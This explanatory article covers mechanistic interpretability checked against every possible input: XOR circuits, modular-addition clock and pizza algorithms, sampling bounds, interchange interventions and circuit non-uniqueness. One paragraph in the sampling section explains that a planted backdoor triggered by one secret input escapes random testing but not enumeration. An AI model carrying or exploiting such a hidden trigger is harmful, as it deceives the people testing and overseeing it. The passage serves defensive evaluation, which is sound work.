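# Checking interpretability claims against every possible input

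## What it means to check a network on every input

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its answers by finding the steps of the calculation inside it. Much of the interest is in large language models, where they can test an explanation only on a sample of prompts because nobody can list every text a user might type. But some of the networks they have studied most closely do far smaller tasks, such as adding two numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. A computer can run such a network on all 12,769 possible inputs in seconds. Researchers then know what the network outputs for every input, and can check an explanation of how it works against all of them.

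### A network small enough to write out

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. The first layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers stored in the network (the *weights*), adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing every negative number with zero, and passes the output to the next layer, which does much the same. A training program sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them over many rounds until the network answers a set of example questions correctly, so a network can work without anyone knowing how. The weights stay fixed after training, but the numbers computed along the way, the *activations*, vary with the input. The last layer gives each possible answer a score, its *logit*, and the network's prediction is the answer with the highest logit.

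A small network can compute XOR, which takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One internal unit computes u = a + b, and a second computes v = max(0, a + b − 1). The output is u − 2v. To keep the example short, this is a single number rather than one logit for 0 and another for 1.

| a, b | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
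| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Here the explanation is easy to find. The unit u counts the ones, v is positive only when there are two, and the last step uses v to cancel the count. This is a *mechanistic explanation*, a claim about which algorithm the network carries out and which of its parts carry it out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls these the "what" and the "where". In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) also require an explanation to refer to things that really exist in the model, give a causal chain from one step to the next, and make predictions that a test could refute. They insist on tests because several published explanations of networks looked plausible but turned out not to match the internals.

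An explanation of a network with thousands of units usually covers only some of them. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, performs the task. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), a component can be a single neuron or a much larger block. To test a circuit, researchers must decide what to do with everything outside it. They usually use *ablation*, which means removing or replacing a component's activity to see what changes. They set the activity to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to values recorded on other inputs.

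The choice of replacement value affects the result, even in the XOR network. Setting v to zero gives outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 2, so only the last row breaks, as the explanation predicts. The average of v over the four inputs is 0.25, a value v never takes, and fixing v at that average changes all four outputs, to −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Hadad and colleagues make a similar complaint about zero ablation in larger networks, where the later layers may never have received a zero in training.

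*Faithfulness* is how closely a circuit or an explanation matches what the full network computes. One measure is circuit error, which Méloux and colleagues use. It is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. The circuit is compared with the network rather than with the correct answer, so if the network gets 7 + 9 wrong, a faithful circuit gives the same wrong answer.

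### Counting the inputs

Circuit error is a share of a set of inputs, so it means little until the researcher names the set. The *input domain* of a claim about a network is the set of inputs over which the claim should hold. *Exhaustive enumeration*, or brute force, means running the network on every input in that domain. For five well-studied tasks, simple multiplication gives the number of inputs.

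| Task | One input | Inputs in the domain | Ordered pairs of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | two bits | 2² = 4 | 16 |
| Addition modulo 59 | two numbers from 0 to 58 | 59² = 3,481 | about 12 million |
| Addition modulo 113 | two numbers from 0 to 112 | 113² = 12,769 | about 163 million |
| Combining permutations of five objects | two permutations | 120² = 14,400 | about 207 million |
| Largest of four numbers | four numbers from 0 to 63 | 64⁴ = 16,777,216 | about 281 trillion |

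Addition modulo 59 wraps round to zero at 59, so 58 + 3 gives 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used that modulus, and *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used 113. The sums 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 count as separate inputs because the network receives the two numbers in different positions and may treat the two orders differently. In the permutation task, each input is a pair of rearrangements, and the answer is the single rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. Five objects have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 rearrangements.

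The last row is close to the ceiling, at least for the researchers who worked on it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose sequences of four because four was the longest for which they could feasibly run everything. They put the cost at about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion, and a fifth number would have raised the count of sequences past a billion. (Their main subject is how to guarantee a network's accuracy with less work than that.)

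Even in these tidy domains, researchers must decide what counts as an input. The network of Nanda and colleagues receives each number as a list of 113 entries, with a single 1 and 112 zeros, but it could process any list of 113 numbers. Méloux and colleagues trained XOR networks on zeros and ones with random noise added, so the "four inputs" include only the combinations without noise.

### What a sample can show

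Suppose someone runs the modulo-113 network on 1,000 of the 12,769 possible input pairs, chosen at random, and every answer is right. The network could still be wrong on any of the other 11,769 pairs.

Call the true share of failures p. One random pair comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent pairs all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. Once that probability drops below 5%, a clean sample would have been a surprise, and by the usual convention the tester rules out a p that large with 95% confidence. The boundary sits where

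(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Doctors know this as a rule of thumb. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report a run of operations without complications, provided n is above 30.

With n = 1,000 the bound is 0.3% of the 12,769 pairs, so a thousand correct answers are compatible with about 38 wrong ones elsewhere in the table. Drawing the pairs without repeats lowers this slightly, to 36. The percentage does not depend on the size of the domain, so a larger domain can contain more undetected failures. For the largest-of-four task, a thousand correct answers are compatible with about 50,000 failures.

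That is a worst case, but real networks do fall in this range. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks on the largest-of-four task and found an average accuracy of 0.9992 over the whole domain. A network with that accuracy fails on about 13,400 sequences, yet a random sample of 1,000 would include none of them about 45% of the time.

More sampling lowers the bound slowly. A tester who draws pairs at random with repeats needs around 38,000 runs to bring it down to a single failure among the 12,769 pairs, three times as many runs as checking every pair once.

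Rare failures are harder to catch because the bound limits how many inputs fail but not which ones. If exactly one pair out of 12,769 is wrong, a sample of 1,000 misses it 92% of the time. If one sequence out of 64⁴ is wrong, a sample of the same size finds it about once in 16,800 attempts. Exceptions to an explanation can also be confined to a small set of inputs. According to Gross and colleagues, their networks pick out the largest number and copy it to the output, and the copying becomes unreliable only when all four numbers are below about 7. That set contains 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences, and about 87% of samples of 1,000 include none of them.

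Deliberate failures are an even bigger problem for random testing. Someone who plants a backdoor, by training a network to misbehave on one secret input, will choose an input that testers are unlikely to draw and can later supply it on purpose. The failure rate on random inputs is then almost unrelated to the harm. Enumeration finds such an input as easily as any other, provided it is inside the domain and the tester knows the right answer for it.

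### Outputs, activations and interventions

Two researchers can both run every input and still have checked very different things.

The simplest check compares every output with the correct answer. Nanda and colleagues trained their main network on 30% of the pairs and measured its accuracy on all the rest. A stricter check also compares logits. Two networks can both score the right answer highest on every input but give it different scores, and those differences carry information about the calculation. Zhong and colleagues compared candidate formulas with every logit their network produced, a total of 59 × 59 × 59 = 205,379 numbers for modulus 59.

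A researcher can also record a network's internal activations on every input. Nanda and colleagues plotted the activation of a single neuron for every combination of the two numbers and found a regular wave pattern. Their network has 512 such neurons in its hidden layer, so a full record of that layer holds about 6.5 million numbers, a small amount of data for a modern computer. But a complete record doesn't show which of those numbers affect the output. Suppose the XOR network had a third unit that copies the input a and has a weight of zero in the output. The record would show that the unit matches a on every input, even though the unit has no effect on the output.

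Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found the same problem in a language network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a piece of information from the activations. At nearly every location the researchers tested, the probes could recover the relation between two noun phrases. But when the researchers changed the activations, they found that only a few of those locations affected the answer through that relation.

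Their method of changing activations, the *interchange intervention*, copies an internal activation from a run on one input into a run on another. They explain it with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores that sum at some site, and then adds z. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The activation at the site is then copied from a run on the source input (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the site now holds 9 instead of 3, and the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If the site stored only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if later layers ignored the site, it would stay at 6. Each swap therefore distinguishes several hypotheses that predict the same outputs on ordinary runs.

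The hypothesis has to hold for every choice of base and source, and a domain of N inputs has N² ordered pairs. With digits from 0 to 9, the three-number example has 1,000 inputs and a million swaps. For permutations of five objects, 14,400 inputs give 207,360,000 swaps per site. Geiger and colleagues had far too many inputs for this on their sentence task, so they took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and ran all million ordered pairs among them. They also counted separately the swaps that should change the answer, since a swap that should leave the answer unchanged can succeed at a site that has no effect on it.

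*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the usual score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the proposed algorithm give the same output. If base and source are always the same input, the paper notes, this score reduces to ordinary accuracy. Checking the network's output on every input therefore covers only the swaps where base and source are the same, which in the permutation task are 14,400 of 207 million.

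Checking an explanation with two internal steps requires swaps at two sites at once, each with its own source, so the count rises to N³. Geiger and colleagues work through a case small enough to check completely. The input is two pairs of shapes, with each shape one of three kinds, and the network must decide whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal. There are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, which gives 81² = 6,561 swaps at one site and 81³ = 531,441 at two. They built a network by hand to follow the obvious algorithm and used a program to check that it agreed with the algorithm in every case. The permutation task would require about 3 trillion two-site swaps.

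The researcher also has to find where the network represents each proposed step. A layer of 512 neurons has 2⁵¹² subsets, and the step might be represented in any of them, or in a direction that spans many neurons. Interchange interventions at least keep the possible values finite, because they use only activations that some input produces. If the researcher can set activations to arbitrary numbers instead, there are infinitely many possible interventions.

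A study can test every input and still only sample its interventions. Méloux and colleagues note that sampling is common practice for interchange intervention accuracy. The 3/n bound then applies to the interventions. If a thousand random swaps at one site in a permutation network all succeed, up to about 620,000 of the possible swaps there could still fail.

### What a complete table leaves open

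Enumeration establishes what a network does on the stated domain, but not how it does it or what it does on inputs outside that domain. A second XOR network shows both gaps. One unit computes a − b and the other b − a, again with negative values replaced by zero, and the output is their sum. The four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, the same as before, but nothing in this network counts ones. Someone with only the table of outputs could offer the counting explanation for either network, but it would be wrong for this one.

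Trained networks also differ in this way. Zhong and colleagues found networks that use different algorithms to add modulo 59, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a permutation network for which two research teams published incompatible explanations. Interventions rule out some candidate algorithms but may leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues found XOR networks in which more than one algorithm passes every swap.

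The two hand-built networks agree on all four rows of the table but can disagree on inputs outside the domain. At a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the subtracting network outputs 0. Neither output is wrong, because XOR is not defined there, but no one could have predicted either from checking the four rows. Similarly, Hadad and colleagues warn that a circuit may match the full network at every point on a finite list but stop matching it after a small change to the input.

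## XOR networks small enough to list every circuit

XOR has only four inputs, so checking an XOR network completely takes four runs. Méloux and colleagues used networks so small that they could also list the candidate explanations and test each one, which shows whether more than one passes. Researchers can rarely do this, and normally publish the first explanation they find that passes their tests.

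Statisticians call an unknown quantity *identifiable* if enough data would determine its value. Two numbers are not identifiable from their sum, for example, because a sum of 10 could come from 3 and 7 or from 4 and 6, and measuring the sum again won't help. For a network, the unknown is the explanation, and the data are the results of the tests the researcher applies. The explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes those tests.

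### Four searches through one network

The main network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Every neuron is connected to everything in the previous layer, which makes 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections. Each connection can be kept or cut, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies for explaining a network. *Where-then-what* means finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then working out what the circuit computes. *What-then-where* means picking an algorithm that would solve the task, then looking for the part of the network that carries it out. The researchers ran a search for each of the two steps in each strategy.

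The circuit search goes through subsets of the network and keeps those with zero circuit error, meaning they match the full network's answer on every input. There are four possible inputs, so a single mismatch gives a circuit error of 25%.

The interpretation search looks for ways to read each surviving circuit as a diagram of logic gates, such as AND (1 if both inputs are 1) and OR (1 if at least one is). A reading assigns a gate to each neuron. Because an activation can be any number, the reading also needs a rule for turning it into 0 or 1, such as a cut-off. The reading is a *consistent mapping* if, for every input to the circuit, each gate turns the values read off the neurons below into the value read off its own neuron.

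The algorithm search starts with gate diagrams that compute XOR. It scores each diagram by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of activation swaps whose result the diagram predicts. Each site requires only 16 swaps.

The location search then looks for every group of neurons where a given algorithm gets a perfect score. The possible placements are also few enough to list. If a diagram has two internal gates, each of the six hidden neurons can belong to one gate, the other or neither, which gives 602 placements, excluding those that leave a gate without neurons.

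### The same neurons read as different gates

A network built by hand shows how one circuit can have several consistent mappings. Its first layer has two neurons, p = 2a + b and q = a + 2b. The rest of the network computes s = (p + q)/3, the number of ones in the input. It then outputs s − 2 × max(0, s − 1), which equals XOR on all four inputs.

| a, b | p | q | Cut p at 0.5 and q at 2.5 | Cut both at 1.5 | Output |
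|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

With the cut-offs in the fourth column, p computes OR, q computes AND, and the output is "OR and not AND". With the cut-offs in the fifth column, p passes on a, q passes on b, and all the computation happens later, as "a and not b, or b and not a". Both decompositions give the right output in all four rows. Swapping the cut-offs in the fourth column gives a third reading, in which p computes AND and q computes OR. So three people who had seen every activation of the same neuron could disagree about whether it computes OR, AND, or nothing.

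Swaps can distinguish these readings. Suppose the base input is (0, 1), where p = 1 and q = 2, and we replace p with its value from a run on (0, 0), which is 0. Then s = 2/3 and the output is 2/3, which counts as 1 with a cut-off of 0.5. If p held OR, the swap would have changed OR from 1 to 0, and the output should have become 0. If p held a, the output should still be 1, as it is, because a is 0 in both runs. Over all 16 swaps of p, the OR-and-AND reading predicts the output correctly 11 times and the pass-it-on reading 14 times.

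Neither score is perfect because the network adds p and q as plain numbers. Half-way values therefore affect its computation, but any account in terms of zeros and ones leaves them out. Someone who checked consistency only on the four ordinary runs would have accepted all three readings and missed the addition.

### What the lists contained

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy in the trained network. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings as logic gates. This gives about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and a reading that pass the where-then-what tests for a task with four possible inputs.

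The average is so large because the choices for each neuron multiply. Five neurons with three or four admissible readings each would give around 500 combinations if the choices were independent. The total also depends on which explanations count as different. "OR and not AND" is logically the same as "neither NOR nor AND", where NOR is the opposite of OR, and a reader who treats the two as one explanation would probably get a smaller total. But the OR and AND readings of p above can't both be right about what that neuron computes, whatever notation is used.

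What-then-where did better but still left more than one answer. For two candidate algorithms, the researchers found 159 minimal placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, where *minimal* means that no neuron can be dropped from the placement. Several placements can arise harmlessly when a network computes a value in its first hidden layer and passes it unchanged to the second, because swapping the value in either layer then has the same effect. This can't explain all the results, because the researchers also found different algorithms that align with the same network, and called some of the surviving explanations incompatible.

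The count of 85 perfect circuits is complete for that one network. The count of 159 what-then-where explanations is a lower bound, because it covers only two algorithms and leaves out placements with superfluous neurons. The 535.8 figure depends on which gates and reading rules the search allowed, and would be higher if the search had allowed more of them.

Wider networks had more valid explanations and many more possible circuits to search. A network with two hidden layers of two neurons has 10 connections and 1,024 subsets of them, while one with two layers of five has 40 connections and about 1.1 trillion subsets. The number of valid explanations fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, perhaps because it then had fewer spare neurons, but it did not fall to one. Training for longer or changing the noise on the inputs didn't eliminate the multiple explanations either.

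*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on small Boolean networks, supports the same conclusion. Larger hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits, and networks trained on simpler tasks had more redundant circuits. Training methods that push a network to use few connections correlated only weakly with uniqueness, though many researchers would expect them to help.

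Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to classify images of handwritten digits. They searched only its last layers and found 3,209 valid circuits, which is a lower bound for the whole network because the earlier layers could add more. The evidence for each circuit is weaker than in the XOR case, because nobody can test every possible image, and a circuit that is valid on the images tested might fail on others.

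### Trying to break the tie

If 85 circuits agree on all four inputs, separating them requires some other test. *Which Circuit is it?*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer unruly abstractions, reports several. The writer trained networks with two small hidden layers on XOR and other gates and listed the possible subcircuits. The labels #34 and #44 refer to two subcircuits that keep different sets of neurons.

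Both of these subcircuits give the right answer on all four binary inputs, as do several others. Choosing the smallest doesn't identify a single subcircuit, because some perfect subcircuits have the same number of connections arranged differently. Their logits differ, but the full network's logits aren't ideal either, so it is unclear how closely a subcircuit should match them.

The author then added random noise to the four binary inputs, and every subcircuit disagreed with the full network some of the time. By eye, #44 followed the full network's logits better near (0, 0), but #34 agreed with its final answer more often. Stretching the inputs, for instance from (0, 1) to (0, 10), did not show which of the two was better either.

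A second network, trained with almost no noise, behaved differently. Its training fixed the answers at the four corners of the square and left everything in between more or less to chance. Two subcircuits that were both perfect at the corners had very different boundaries between 0 and 1 elsewhere. One of them, #44, did better under noise than a third subcircuit, #47, but #47 did better on stretched inputs. Some subcircuits even did better than the full network under noise, which is a reason for caution about the whole exercise, because a subcircuit that outperforms the network doesn't represent it faithfully.

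Interventions gave a clearer but still modest result. For the first network, the author changed the activity of neurons inside each subcircuit and compared the effect on the subcircuit with the effect on the full network. With ordinary activation values, #34 matched the network slightly better than the others. With extreme values, most subcircuits passed, probably because the neurons' response flattens out at the extremes and hides any difference. Changing neurons *outside* the subcircuit should have had little effect if the subcircuit explained the behaviour. This held for ordinary values, but extreme values made every subcircuit fail. #34 had the highest simple average across the four tests, but the author thought the gap was too small to be decisive.

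The fourth post, *comparing across possible worlds*, treats the whole subcircuit as one part and mixes activity from two runs. Several subcircuits scored perfectly on sufficiency (the subcircuit's own activity is enough to restore the original answer) and necessity (disturbing the subcircuit destroys the answer). Their scores differed only when the author patched the rest of the network instead. Completeness measures whether the rest could restore the answer without the subcircuit, and independence measures whether disturbing the rest would disrupt the answer. One choice of neurons, #34, scored highest on both.

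But #34 only specifies which neurons to keep. Several sets of connections among those neurons reproduce XOR, some of them neither containing nor contained in the others, and the top sets all had the same four scores. So the strictest test in the series identified the neurons in one small network, but not the connections between them. Like most of this work, the series looks at where the computation happens, so even if the connections were settled, someone would still have to work out what each neuron computes.

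### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations might serve equally well if the purpose is to predict what a network will do or to change it. An engineer who wants to switch off a behaviour needs only one set of components that works, even if other sets would work too. The researchers think uniqueness matters if the aim is to understand the network, though they add that some sciences accept several valid theories of the same thing.

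This seems right for prediction on inputs where the explanations give the same answers. But predicting XOR on four inputs doesn't require an explanation, because the table already lists the answers. People want explanations mainly for inputs they haven't tried, and in the network trained without noise, equally perfect subcircuits can give different answers on those inputs. Control has a similar limit, because two readings that predict the same effect for every intervention tried so far may predict different effects for the next one.

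Some uses also require two people to reach the same conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, considers a company that has to file documents under the EU AI Act explaining how its system reaches decisions. Mahale searched GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, for a circuit that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The search was repeated with different settings for seven choices an analyst makes, such as how to ablate components and how to score the result, using only options from published work. Of the 7,561 combinations of settings that produced a circuit, 41% led to the conclusion that the behaviour depends on a broad circuit mainly in the early layers, and 28% led to the conclusion that it depends on a small circuit mainly in the late layers. An auditor could reasonably object to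 this disagreement even if each circuit worked well as a tool.

In Mahale's study, two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73% of the time. Part of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from ten connections to ten thousand. When the statements name only the layers and the circuits are the same size, the figure falls to 27%.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* avoids the problem by defining a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without writing the interpretation down. The test could help carry a finding from one model to another, but an auditor couldn't use it to learn what either model does.

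### Stricter criteria

Another reply is that uniqueness matters, but the tests are too weak to establish it. In the hand-built network, swaps ruled out all three readings that the ordinary runs had allowed, and in the LessWrong series, two extra tests narrowed a group of tied subcircuits to one choice of neurons. Méloux and colleagues suggest imposing stronger causal constraints or using several criteria at once.

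The result of a causal test also depends on which functions the researcher may use to translate activations into the steps of an algorithm. If any function is allowed, the translation itself could compute XOR from activations that merely preserve a and b, and the researcher could wrongly attribute that computation to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves more generally that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently powerful translation can map any neural network to any algorithm. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear translations, such as a weighted sum of neurons with a cut-off. But then the uniqueness of the result depends partly on the assumption that networks store information linearly, which the swaps do not test.

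*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes an approach from the study of complex systems that could serve as a criterion with a single answer. It keeps just enough information about a system's past to predict its future and discards the rest. Each system has only one such summary, apart from relabelling, but that summary may not be the explanation researchers want. If the goal is to predict an XOR network's output, the least information that predicts it is the output bit itself, so the criterion would pick out a unique explanation with no steps. Applying the criterion to the network's internal activity would keep more of the steps, but the researcher would again have to choose which activity to include.

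*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) proposes a less ambitious step, having researchers state the assumptions under which their method would single out one explanation. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways. Stating these assumptions wouldn't reduce the number of XOR circuits, but readers would know what the choice of a particular circuit depends on.

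### Are tiny networks a special case?

An XOR network with six hidden neurons may contain so many circuits because it has far more capacity than it needs. A language model has to fit a huge number of skills into its weights, which might leave less room for duplicate circuits. The number of circuits fell when a network learned several gates at once, which gives this explanation some support.

Results from language models mostly go against it. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the sentence-completion task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and both scored 100%, but they shared only 96 connections. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

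It is less clear that GPT-2 uses both circuits when it runs normally. When Chen and colleagues removed the smaller circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the larger circuit works only when most of the model is removed. The result still shows that the usual tests don't identify a unique circuit in a real language model.

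Circuits with few connections in common might still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that structural differences are not enough to show that two circuits are distinct mechanisms. If so, a search that finds many circuits could be finding versions of the same mechanism. Mahale checked for this by comparing the GPT-2 circuits' behavior as well as their connections. The circuits' behavior agreed barely more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On that evidence the circuits are not interchangeable, though the test covered only one model, one task and a pool that mixes circuits of many sizes.

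*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) comes closest to repeating the XOR exercise in language models. Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from a run on the first step alone. In three models with one to two billion weights, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the correct one for 28 of 32 questions. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one.

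The smallest subset of the 12 neurons that changed the preference had between one and eight members. For 17 of the 28 questions, Yavuz found two such subsets with no neuron in common. Such pairs were much more common when the model was unsure, appearing for 13 of the 15 questions where the correct answer had a small lead and 4 of the 13 where it had a large one. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the data, so the pattern still needs to be confirmed. If it holds, explanations may be closer to unique for answers a model is confident about.

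All 4,096 subsets come from 12 neurons that Yavuz had picked in advance, so the rest of the model could contain more alternatives. For models of this size, the inputs are also only a sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the measured effect of a component varies a lot from one input to another. Two researchers using different prompts could therefore report different circuits, even if testing every input would have left only one. XOR networks can be tested on every input, so their count of 85 circuits is easier to interpret than any of the language-model counts.

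### Why the list can't grow with the network

With 18 connections, trying every subset is easy. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections in the version of its wiring diagram that Mahale used, so the number of subsets has 9,781 digits. A good algorithm can often search a large space by skipping nearly all of the candidates. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether such an algorithm exists for finding circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, the type of network used in the XOR examples and a building block of language models.

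The basic problem is to find a circuit, within a given size limit, that gives the same answer as the network on one given input. Checking a proposed circuit takes a single run, but finding one is *NP-complete*. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for any NP-complete problem, including many in scheduling and logic, and such a method for one of them would lead to fast methods for all the others.

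Finding a circuit that matches the network on all possible inputs is even harder. Even checking a candidate is difficult, because a network with n binary inputs has 2ⁿ possible input combinations, and a single disagreement rules the circuit out. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version of the problem belongs to a class one level up (Σ₂ᵖ-complete), which computer scientists believe is strictly harder. They see this gap as part of the reason circuits that look faithful on a test set turn out not to be faithful in general. The gap hardly matters for XOR, which has only four possible input combinations.

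Counting the circuits, which produced the figure of 85, is also hard. Even for a single input, it is #P-complete, the counting equivalent of NP-complete. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size.

These worst-case results show that no method can be fast on every network unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. Trained networks might still have a structure that makes them easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

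Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier target, the *quasi-minimal* circuit. It reproduces the network's answer on a given input and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would change that answer, but it may also contain any number of superfluous neurons. A search can find one by removing neurons one at a time, in any order, until the answer changes. The circuit just before that step is quasi-minimal. In the interesting cases, the answer is wrong once every neuron is gone, so it must change at some step, and the search takes at most one run per neuron. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that current automated tools, which also delete components one by one, succeed mainly at finding circuits of this kind. Removing the neurons in a different order can lead to a different circuit, and the procedure doesn't show how many others exist.

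## Modular addition and its rival algorithms

A network with hundreds of neurons has too many circuits to list, so researchers usually work out a single algorithm from its weights and then test it. They have done this most often for addition modulo a prime, but published accounts of how networks perform this addition still conflict.

### Adding on a clock face

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, to add modulo 113. The first part of the layer, called *attention*, combines information about the two numbers in proportions that can depend on those numbers. A set of 512 neurons then processes the result. The network memorised its training examples early on but answered other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 rounds of training, a delay called *grokking*.

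The researchers worked out an algorithm from the trained weights. Zhong and colleagues later named it the *clock*. It places each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus, and k is a whole number called the *frequency*. With k = 1, the numbers go once round the circle in order. With k = 5, each step is five times as long, so the numbers sit in a different order.

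Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network has only the coordinates to work with, so it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

The score for a candidate answer c is

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) × cos wc + sin w(a + b) × sin wc,

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

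Adding 10 and 5 on a 12-hour clock illustrates the arithmetic. With k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 10 and 5 have angles of 300° and 150° and sit at (0.5, −0.866) and (−0.866, 0.5). The first identity gives −0.433 + 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, three hours from zero, so the answer is 3. The score is 1 for 3, 0.866 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9, which is on the opposite side of the clock.

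The right answer leads by only 0.134, and the lead shrinks as the modulus grows. With 113 numbers and one frequency, the runner-up scores 0.998. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the lead, because neighbours on one circle are far apart on another. On the 12-hour clock, a frequency of 5 gives steps of 150°, so the answers 2 and 4 now score −0.866. With both frequencies, the right answer totals 2 and no other answer totals more than 1. The modulus-113 network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

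### Tests over all 12,769 pairs

The network produces 113 logits for each pair, or 1,442,897 in all. Nanda and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the five clock scores to these logits, adjusting only its five weights, and it explained 95% of the variance. They then replaced the network's logits with the formula's and measured the *loss*, an error score that also penalises right answers given with low confidence. The loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This suggests the unexplained 5% is mostly noise, although, as with the XOR subcircuits, a replacement that outperforms the network is not a perfect copy of it.

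They also removed frequencies from the logits. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five cut it by 70%. They found ten directions in the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, that carry nearly everything the output uses. Without these directions the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

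Individual neurons also fit the account. For 433 of the 512, a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Replacing these neurons' activations with the polynomials raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

These tests are strong and include ablations as well as fits, but they mainly establish what goes into the neurons and what comes out. The researchers found cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b) in the neurons' output, with fits of 93% to 98%, but didn't show how the neurons produce them.

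### The pizza

The clock algorithm has to multiply, because the trigonometric identities it uses contain products such as cos wa × cos wb. Attention can multiply, since the proportions in which it mixes numbers can depend on those numbers. To see what happens without this multiplication, Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at constant proportions. With constant attention, the neurons receive little more than the sum of the two inputs' embeddings (an *embedding* is the list of numbers that represents an input inside the network). These networks still reached 100% accuracy, using an algorithm that the researchers called the *pizza*.

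The pizza starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two points. By another pair of school identities, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second bracket gives a direction at half the required angle. The factor in front gives the distance from the centre, and when it is negative the midpoint lies on the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The region closest to that line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza, hence the name.

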